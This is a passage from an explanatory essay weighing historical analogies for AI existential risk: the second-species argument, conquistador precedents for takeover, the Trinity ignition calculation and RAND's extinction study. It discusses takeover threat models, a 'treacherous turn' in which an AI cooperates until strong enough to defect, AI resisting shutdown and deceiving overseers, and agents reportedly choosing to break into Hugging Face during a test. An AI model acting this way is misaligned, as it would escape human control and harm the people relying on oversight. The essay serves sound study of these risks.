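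So the premise survives in an altered form, in which control came from large, connected populations of capable minds with access to resources. A warning based on this version applies more to millions of AI systems working throughout the economy than to a single brilliant system in a laboratory. A population also doesn't need a very advanced culture to do damage, since people without cities or writing probably helped exterminate the giant animals of Australia and the Americas.

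### Corporations, calculators and a child king

Corporations already outperform individuals at thinking and coordinating. A large one combines the knowledge of many thousands of specialists, operates on several continents and pursues profit, a goal that often conflicts with what the public wants. AI Impacts raises corporations as an objection to a closely related argument, about competent agents with bad goals, and asks why corporations are not an existential risk. It also suggests that people cope with companies by keeping track of which are trustworthy and making them compete, and that they could treat AI systems the same way.

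A corporation differs from a highly capable AI in several ways. It consists of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and who need the same air and food as everybody else. It cannot make ten thousand copies of its best engineer. Most importantly, it is more capable than any one customer but much less capable than the society around it, which has courts, police and rival firms. The second species argument is about an AI more capable than humanity as a whole, including its institutions and tools. Grace thinks this level would be hard to reach and would keep rising, because people will have AI tools too, and an independent AI might not be much better than a person with such a tool.

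Corporations have also been more dangerous than the objection implies. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company sent soldiers to the Banda Islands, where they killed, enslaved or expelled most of the inhabitants to secure a monopoly on nutmeg. The English East India Company ruled much of India with a private army until the British government took over in 1858. Both companies behaved much worse where nobody stronger could hold them to account. If corporations are a guide, AI would be safe as long as something at least as powerful could check it, and the argument for AI risk is that people will lose the power to do so.

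Other critics doubt that "more intelligent than humans" means anything. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but has no power over anyone. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that the phrase is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would also be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees". He accepts that abilities vary too much for a single scale and does not expect AI to exceed human intelligence at a single moment. The argument depends only on AI being better at the abilities that decide a contest for control, such as planning, persuasion and invention.

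It is unclear how much better than humans AI could become. Grace points out that nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and that no genius could make a fork twice as good. Perhaps no mind could forecast the weather very far ahead. She expects much more room for improvement in tasks where the value of a skill depends on beating the other side, as it does in a struggle for control.

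AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* compares people to a child monarch, who has official power but whose advisers are so much more competent that he can hardly use it in his own interest. This fits better than the gorilla comparison in one respect, because people start with formal authority over AI, which gorillas never had over humans. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, before his first birthday. His nobles governed for about fifteen years and then handed power over, partly because they watched one another and partly because the law of succession protected him. But Henry's disadvantage shrank as he grew up, and people might never catch up with AI.

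### Would a designed mind want control?

One objection is that even a much more capable AI would be harmless if it had no wish to run anything. Russell quotes two people who make this point. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind most current AI), has argued that AIs will have no "self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." unless people build them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that predictions of disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, by a self-described AI researcher, applies the objection to the second species argument. It argues that natural selection shaped people to survive and reproduce, which gave them a reason to seek dominance, and that an AI need not have one. The writer accepts that intelligence is the main cause of human dominance but calls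 extending this to AI "vibe-based".

Russell replies that the drives would appear anyway, as subgoals. A machine that pursues almost any objective will fail if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it has nothing like a fear of death. It has a similar reason to acquire resources. He also doesn't expect greater intelligence to bring better goals, since a self-driving car that becomes a better driver doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert society would understand the problems it was causing. Russell agrees that it might, but says it would have no reason to care.

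This shows that such a machine would have some reason to seek control, but not how strong that reason would be. Grace draws a comparison with her own wish for romance. Taking over the universe would help a little if it were easy, but it is so difficult and would take so many resources that she never considers it. She also imagines highly capable AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. People might end up buying far too much, but killing everyone would never be the best way to increase sales. Whether control is worth pursuing depends on how hard it is to get and how ambitious the goal is, and we can't determine either by reasoning about intelligence in general.

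LeCun's objection also depends on what "build" means. Developers start from a random system and adjust it repeatedly until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its motives directly. AI Impacts notes that they do not understand the mechanisms that result. An AI trained this way could acquire tendencies that nobody chose. Ngo suspects that many training environments reward the pursuit of goals and that some of these goals will grow in scope once the AI is in use. But he admits that his claims about goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism, and that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence.

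If drive was part of what gave humans control over gorillas, humans had a trait that AI may lack, and intelligence alone is not enough to support the conclusion that AI would gain control. LeCun and Pinker are therefore right to reject versions of the argument that mention only intelligence. Their objection is weaker against Ngo's version, which treats the existence of such a drive in AI as a separate claim and gives reasons for it.

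Even an AI devoted to people might leave them with a future that is hard to call good. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans whose goals align with those of ants, and describes their lives in fictional memoirs. In the first, a human building a bridge for his colony hears a cry, grabs a spear and runs to kill an anteater, which he regards as evil incarnate. Conitzer looks for a version that would count as a success from the ants' point of view and finds none completely satisfactory.

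### Sparrows, owls and bees

Nick Bostrom opens his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable. Some sparrows, tired after days of building nests, decide that an owl could do the work for them and protect them from the cat. They set off to find an owl's egg. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough. Two or three birds stay behind to work out how to tame one, and find this difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom says nobody knows how the story ends.

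Bostrom uses the fable to make a point about order. The flock is working on getting the owl, and hardly any of the sparrows are working on how to control it, though that may take longer. The fable is unfair as a prediction, because owls eat sparrows and nobody expects AI to eat people, but his point doesn't depend on that.

Critics who look at ecology as a whole reply that the owl and the sparrow are an unrepresentative pair, and that unequal agents usually settle into one of three stable relationships. Some species benefit each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away and in turn find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could exterminate bees but have good reason to protect them. Other species avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, because leaving is easier than fighting. Most pairs of species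 are indifferent to each other, as people are to nearly all plankton.

These critics also deny that superintelligence would change the pattern. They argue that greater capability makes it easier to exterminate a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one. They cite Grace's observation that the main reason people do not trade with ants is that the two cannot talk to each other, whereas people and AI already can. If people could talk to ants, they might trade with them for work such as inspecting narrow pipes.

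This reply is useful against anyone who thinks that conflicting goals lead automatically to catastrophe, but the counting behind it is doubtful. Most of the peaceful pairs on the list hardly interact, and the stronger party wants nothing that the plankton or the jellyfish need. The record is much worse when both parties want the same land, energy or materials, which is closer to the feared case. The weaker party can also die out through the stronger one's indifference, as the dodo did.

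The claim that capability leaves the pattern unchanged is hard to reconcile with the history of disease. People wanted to be rid of smallpox for centuries but mostly endured it until vaccines and worldwide monitoring made eradication practical. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and international bodies declared the same of rinderpest, a cattle plague, in 2011. Cooperation can also end when something cheaper replaces the partner, as happened to many working horses.

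Uncertainty about the outcome doesn't settle how seriously to take it. In an illustration Ngo borrows from Russell, people receive a message from space announcing that aliens will land within the next century. They might doubt that the message is genuine or that the aliens will be hostile, but they would surely put a great deal of effort into preparing. Ngo warns against pushing this too far. If the probability of an AI catastrophe were much less than 1%, he thinks, the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion that people would need to clear up before they could usefully work on safety.

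### Neanderthals

Neanderthals, the closest known relatives of modern humans, could perhaps have understood what was happening to them, as gorillas and sparrows never could. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom asked why neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals had "flicked the off switch to humanity", though they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary that can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

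That may be true for chimpanzees, but the evidence that Neanderthals lost to superior planners is weak. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, made stone tools, used fire, and had brains about as large as ours. In 2014 Tom Higham and colleagues dated their disappearance from Europe to about 40,000 years ago and estimated that they had overlapped with modern humans there for 2,600 to 5,400 years. That seems too long for a swift conquest, and archaeologists have found little sign of widespread killing.

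Neanderthal populations were small. The genome of a Neanderthal woman from a Siberian cave, published in 2014, showed signs of a small population over a long period, and her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of various sizes without competition from modern humans. They found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random swings in births and deaths could together cause extinction within 10,000 years. This doesn't rule out an effect from modern humans, but it shows that Neanderthals could have died out without a more intelligent rival.

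Other models give modern humans a larger role. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki showed that a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population if it started with a big enough cultural advantage, which fits the view that culture matters more than brainpower. A year later Oren Kolodny and Feldman found that a steady flow of migrants from Africa could have replaced the Neanderthals even if neither group had any advantage. All three models are consistent with the archaeological record, so the Neanderthal case can't settle whether intelligence brought control.

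The Neanderthals did not vanish completely either. They had children with modern humans over several thousand years, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA. People cannot interbreed with software, but some have proposed merging the two. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, who wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". The Neanderthals' merger with modern humans preserved some of their genes but none of their societies.

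### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Unlike the Neanderthal case, the conquests of the sixteenth century left written accounts of how the weaker party lost. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later became known for his forecasts about AI, uses both cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, with the caveat that he is not a historian. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. According to Kokotajlo, Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, was outnumbered in most battles, and completed his plan by 1513.

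Kokotajlo argues against the view that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. The Europeans came from small or distant kingdoms, arrived before the industrial revolution and had weapons that were better but not overwhelmingly so. He attributes their success to this modest technological lead and to strategic and diplomatic cunning, and infers that an AI might also need only a modest lead. He also sees a precedent for the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating, in Cortés, who entered the Aztec capital as a guest and then took the emperor Moctezuma hostage.

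The most serious objection is that the conquerors owed much of their success to disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and, within months and before the final siege, killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, and a large part of the population. In Peru an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and the war between his sons had only just ended when the Spanish captured the winner. If disease decided the outcome, these conquests are weak evidence of what cunning can achieve. An AI could perhaps use a pathogen as a weapon, but that is a different scenario and would need its own argument.

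Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso, or help Europeans take over Africa or Asia, so it can't have been strictly necessary for conquest. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Afonso took ports rather than conquering an empire, and because conquest was slow in Africa, where malaria killed Europeans and so favoured the defenders. Europeans held little there beyond the coast until the late nineteenth century.

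The other half of the objection is that Cortés had local allies. The Aztecs had many enemies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, and Kokotajlo himself puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. The Tlaxcalans saw the siege as the end of their own war, in which the Spanish were useful allies. Historians who stress this have good reason to reject the image of 500 men defeating an empire.

For AI, however, Cortés's allies make the comparison more troubling in one respect. He did not need to be stronger than the Aztecs because he could direct his allies' forces, and after the victory he sent native armies against neighbouring states. An AI without robots or soldiers might similarly work through people who expected to gain from helping it. The Tlaxcalans gained at first and kept some privileges under Spanish rule, but they had helped install rulers they could not later remove.

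Kokotajlo's three cases are all successes, so, like the dodo example, they show what is possible but not how often it happens. By contrast, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four survived the expedition. The last independent Maya kingdom, in what is now Guatemala, held out against the Spanish until 1697.

The Spanish sources are also biased. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, describes how Spanish accounts recast an exploitative project as a just war and made the native population look childlike. Writers who wanted credit for the conquest also had reason to emphasise their own boldness over the role of smallpox and the Tlaxcalans. Kokotajlo's early views on the causes were tentative. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he guessed that steel armour would matter most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, and gave this ranking a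 20% chance of being right. He expected to find that disease in Peru mattered mostly because it reduced the number of native troops and started a civil war. After reading some history books, he said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

AI Impacts objects that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. That is true of countries, but many conquered people died. Winter's *Conquest* recounts how the Dominican priest Bartolomé de Las Casas described massacres by Cortés in Mexico and by Pizarro in Peru. By the 1540s, one Spanish chronicler thought that only about 500 native people remained on Hispaniola, where Las Casas had landed in 1502.

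Colonised peoples also gained independence in ways that may not be open to people under an AI. They could learn their rulers' languages, acquire their weapons and appeal to a sense of justice that many of the rulers' own citizens shared. The rulers' advantage lay in technology and organisation, which later generations of the colonised could match. If an AI's advantage lay in abilities that no human could acquire, time would not help in the same way.

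## The atomic bomb as a measure of danger

While the comparisons with gorillas and conquered peoples are about who would hold power, people who bring up the atomic bomb more often want to convey how much is at stake. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement of May 2023, whose signatories grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale risks."

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some had worked on nuclear danger, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. No leaders of Meta had signed when the Center,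 an American non-profit, released the statement. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared that concern. Limiting the statement to a single sentence helped, because people could sign it without agreeing on how or when a catastrophe would happen.

### What the statement claims

The sentence puts AI on a list of dangers that the world should treat as priorities. It does not rank them or give a probability. It also does not imply that they share a mechanism, since a virus and a warhead kill in different ways. The term "societal-scale" leaves open whether a nuclear war could cause extinction.

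An unlikely danger can deserve the same priority as a more likely one if it would kill more people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people this century and that nuclear war has a 10% chance of killing one billion. The expected deaths are 80 million and 100 million, close enough to justify similar effort. Priority also depends on how much people can do about each danger. Someone could therefore sign the statement while thinking that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction.

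The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) goes further than the statement the signatories signed. It puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which many readers will take to mean that the two dangers are equally large. An older comparison with nuclear war was also bolder than the signed statement. Kemp recalls in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that the declaration of a 1988 conference in Toronto described climate risks as "second only to a global nuclear war".

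*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), calls the analogy between AI and the sudden effects of a nuclear attack misleadingly simple. It proposes nuclear winter as a closer match, which would develop after the explosions and kill mostly through failed harvests, including in countries that were not bombed. The essay also warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The point about suddenness is a fair criticism of people who picture an AI catastrophe as a blast, but the statement itself makes no claim about speed.

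### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having" before the atomic bomb existed. Those scientists had discussed whether the bomb might end the world.

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists in Berkeley, California, to study how an atomic bomb might work. A fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, would be hotter than anything people had made. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), Edward Teller suggested that this heat might cause hydrogen in the air and water to fuse into helium. Fusion also releases energy, so the reaction could heat the surrounding air, start more fusion and consume the whole atmosphere. People later raised the same worry about the oceans.

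Hans Bethe dismissed the idea immediately, but Oppenheimer thought it serious enough to consult Arthur Compton, who directed the project's research in Chicago. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes the reaction that later accounts attribute to Compton, that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

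The physicists had to compare two rates. A patch of burning air gains energy from fusion and loses energy as radiation. If the gain is larger, the patch heats its neighbours and the fire spreads. If the loss is larger, the fire goes out. The reaction they feared most was between two nitrogen nuclei, because air is mostly nitrogen. For the fire to spread, it would have to satisfy

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q > L

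N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The cross-section σ is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, and the brackets mean an average over the speeds that occur at a given temperature. Q is the energy each reaction releases. L is the energy lost per nitrogen nucleus per second, mostly because fast electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. This radiation escapes without keeping the patch hot because air is so transparent to it.

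Nobody had measured σ, the likelihood that nitrogen nuclei would react, so Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller chose values that made the danger look as large as possible. They assumed that nuclei would react almost every time they touched and that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter and reached about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to heat over 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature, far more than any design under consideration could. In a fireball that large, hot electrons would also lose energy by colliding with particles of light, a process called Compton scattering, which would stop the reaction.

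The three physicists found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they called further work highly desirable because their argument was complicated and its experimental basis was poor.

Hackaday dates their report to six months before the first nuclear test, but the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, and Inside Science date it to 1946, a year after the test. The physicists had evidently settled the matter among themselves earlier. In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had put the question "really at rest".

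Many retellings give the odds of destroying the world as three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the odds had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculated odds were slightly lower. Some later writers turned this into one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The 1946 report contains no such probability, only a ratio of losses to gains, and Bethe insisted in 1976 that ignition was impossible and that there had been no odds to calculate. Compton may have meant the figure as a limit on the risk he would accept, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

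The test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Beforehand, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. The explosion was as powerful as about 20,000 tons of TNT, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

### Calculating the risk from AI

People draw two lessons from this episode. The optimistic one is that careful scientists can investigate even a threat to all life and get an answer. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published by Homeland Security News Wire in September 2026, argues that people who warn about AI should show the same discipline. Its main example is the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve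 months. The article accepts that AI differs from the bomb because it is software, spreads through open publication and comes from private companies, but holds that the discipline applies to any technology. It also points out that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction. An outcome's severity is little guide to its probability, so analysts should assess the two separately.

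This is good advice, but the history doesn't support the article's title. In 1942 Teller had a possible mechanism, not extraordinary evidence, and his colleagues thought that was enough reason to check whether their project was safe. By that standard, the company that wants to build the system should provide the evidence.

The pessimistic lesson is that nobody has a theory for calculating the danger of AI. The physicists didn't know how nitrogen nuclei would react, but they knew that a nucleus could not present a target much larger than itself, and they understood how hot electrons radiate. They could therefore assume the worst possible value for each unknown and still reach a reassuring answer. No comparable limit exists for how well an AI might plan or persuade, so analysts who assume the worst about every unknown will always conclude that AI is catastrophic and will learn nothing from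 the exercise.

A careful calculation can also be wrong. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction. The theory they used was far more mature than any that exists for AI.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nevertheless urged AI companies in May 2025 to calculate, before building a superintelligence, the probability that they would lose control of it. He named this probability the Compton constant and estimated it at about 90%. His estimate came from work with three students on a plan in which weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tried to oversee the other, for example by finding a flaw that the other had hidden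 in computer code, and measured how often the overseer won as the gap in ability grew. For a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which in chess means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker, they predicted that oversight would succeed about half the time in a debate game and roughly one time in ten in the other three.

These experiments show how a particular safety plan might fail, and other researchers can repeat or challenge them. But the 90% figure depends on whether games between current language models resemble controlling a superintelligence, and on whether developers would rely on this plan alone. The physicists' formula for radiation from electrons came from a tested theory they had reason to trust at new temperatures, while the curve fitted to the game results has no such theory behind it.

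AI experts also disagree about more than a few unknown values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides mostly differed over forecasts and over what would cause what, and seldom over current facts or values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capable AI will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the method infers premises that speakers left unstated. Still, the study suggests why no one has been able to answer fears about AI the way Bethe answered Teller, when both men accepted the same physics.

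### What a bomb does not do

A nuclear weapon has no goals and explodes only by accident or because somebody decides to use it. People who fear misaligned AI expect a system that pursues its own aims and works around attempts to stop it. This difference matters because nuclear safety depends largely on influencing the people who control the weapons. Atmospheric ignition resembles the feared AI catastrophe more closely than Hiroshima does, in that nobody could have stopped the fire once it had started.

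The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that AI differs less from the bomb than it seems to, because everything AI does comes down to human activity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test for which OpenAI had switched off safeguards. The column blames the people who ran the test. They do bear responsibility, but they had not told the agents to attack that company. The agents chose the target themselves, which a warhead does not do even when its guards leave the door open.

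Another difference is that people have seen what the bomb can do. The city of Hiroshima estimates that the bomb had killed about 140,000 people there by the end of 1945. After that, nobody needed an argument to believe that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. AI has caused no disaster on that scale, so comparing it to the bomb uses the horror of a real event to describe a danger that is still hypothetical.

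Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, objects that extinction claims cannot be proved wrong. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told Scripps News. She is right that a vague prediction with no deadline can survive any evidence. But the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence against the danger, for the same reason that a list of past false alarms is. The Berkeley physicists had no demonstration either, so they broke the hypothesis into parts they could check.

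The years before Hiroshima are also a less encouraging model than Hendrycks implied. Nuclear scientists did discuss the dangers in advance, but in secret. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. A panel that included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and the government bombed Hiroshima two months later.

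### Would anything kill everyone?

Nuclear war might also fail to cause human extinction, which makes it an odd measure of extinction risk. Scripps News describes nuclear weapons as "generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life". Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, came to a different conclusion. In a 2025 study, he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

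A RAND team assumed that an AI could somehow launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Even then, people would be too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Firestorms over the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The team also considered how an AI might cause a nuclear war. A government might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might take control of poorly protected systems. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear weapons.

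The results for the other two routes were less reassuring. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. To kill the rest, an AI would have to reach isolated communities while the workers who ran its power stations were dying. The researchers could neither rule out extinction by this route nor determine whether it was likely. They concluded that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, was a true extinction threat. Somebody who secretly manufactured enough of certain extremely potent greenhouse gases could make the planet too hot to live on, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

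For any of these routes, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- access to the systems that control physical equipment;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it or fail to notice.

The routes could also work together. A less lethal pathogen might be enough if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres, and a small remnant of humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter makes a similar point about nuclear war alone, citing two models from 2022 in which a full-scale war reduces the value of humanity's long-term future by 24% and 7% respectively. The commenter thinks both figures are too high but still expects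 a large war to raise the risk of extinction later. So nuclear war could be an existential risk even if it did not kill everyone.

The requirement of an objective conflicts with the dodo argument, in which extinction needs no hostility. The RAND team thought that no one could unintentionally produce enough greenhouse gases to cause extinction, because they would have to hide the work from people who would otherwise stop it. That reasoning holds while people can still stop it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, was describing a later stage when he told Scripps News that AIs which wanted more computers and did not care about people would by default "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". He added that he worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and build its own nuclear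 weapons or something more advanced, not about one that takes ours. The RAND study is a good test of known weapons, but it cannot rule out extinction caused by technology that nobody has invented.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, makes a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that an AI would not need to kill everybody to take control. By its count, German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, about 0.01% of the nine million people in the Netherlands, and the country then surrendered. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked. A commenter replied that this moves the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone, and that critics should name a strategy that would work.

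The Rotterdam ratio is misleading because the Dutch army surrendered to a large invading force that threatened to bomb more cities, and the deaths in Rotterdam measure only a small part of that force's power. But the occupation supports the Observatory's broader point. Once the Germans controlled the country, they murdered about three-quarters of its Jews, most of whom they deported with the help of Dutch officials and railways. RAND's population arithmetic assumes that the attacker cannot reach the survivors, which is much less plausible if the attacker already governs them.

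Vermeer has since turned his criticism on the forecasts themselves. He told the Los Angeles Times that predictions of extinction by AI look like expert forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The wide range of forecasts gives him some support. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study, 89 "superforecasters" with unusually good records put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain an eightyfold gap. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and that predictions diverge so widely "because we are clueless".

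But ignorance doesn't justify confidence in a low number. If the assumptions behind a 30% forecast are untestable, so are many of those behind a 0.38% forecast. The same applies to RAND's study, which had to assume that a future AI would use one of three methods that people already understand. The Los Angeles Times reports that Vermeer's team thought extinction threats should probably be ruled out, but the team's own conclusion about pathogens was more cautious.

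RAND's list of four requirements is more useful than any of these percentages, because researchers can look for signs of each. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites a similar list in connection with the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems cannot cause a loss of human control. According to that list, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted on their own in harmful ways. Listing requirements doesn't give a probability, but the physicists took a similar approach in 1942, when they asked what a fire in the air would need to keep burning.

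## The atomic bomb as a model for controlling AI

People who believe that AI could be as dangerous as the atomic bomb tend to ask how governments have managed the bomb. Governments have done better than many experts expected. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although John F. Kennedy predicted that 25 to 30 would have them by the 1970s. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, the political scientist Graham Allison attributes this record to luck and decades of persistent work by American governments, and he advises people alarmed by AI to study what earlier generations did.

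The United States raced to build the bomb, offered to hand it to an international authority, helped to set up an inspectorate, tried to deny the weapon to most of the world and threatened to destroy any country that attacked it. Each of these has become a model for AI policy, so two people who both say that AI is like nuclear weapons may want opposite things.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the peace researcher Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then checked their reference lists for more. She included only works that dealt mainly with AI risk or governance, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. The works fall into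 four problem areas: the early development and control of a new technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful despite the large differences that often lead critics to dismiss the comparison. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help analysts describe a rivalry precisely. It can also help people avoid policies that failed, and even learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. Finally, it widens the range of policies people will consider, because serious statesmen once discussed giving up national control of the most powerful weapon in the world.

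Her selection rules favour this conclusion. They excluded works that examined the comparison but made no recommendations, so most of the 43 are by people who thought nuclear history had something to offer. A wider range of options also doesn't help anyone choose among them, since the same history makes both a crash programme and an international ban seem reasonable.

### A state-led race

The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942 because physicists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The army ran it, and it used 0.4% of the country's economic output, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and when the paper came out Alexandr Wang was head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI.

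In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites both as signs of how common the comparison has become in government.

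The first difficulty is that Washington does not own AI the way it owned the atomic bomb. A December 2025 column in the South China Morning Post compares the Manhattan Project with the Genesis Mission, a White House plan to combine the resources of the Department of Energy and Californian technology companies. The column argues that the American state has gone from owner to "mere tenant".

The original race, against Germany, also rested on a mistake. The German army decided in 1942 that it could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and Allied intelligence confirmed in late 1944 that Germany had none. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly all his colleagues carried on. An opinion piece on Common Dreams uses this history to argue against trying to stay safe by outpacing rivals. American politicians made a similar mistake in the late 1950s when they warned that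 the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful.

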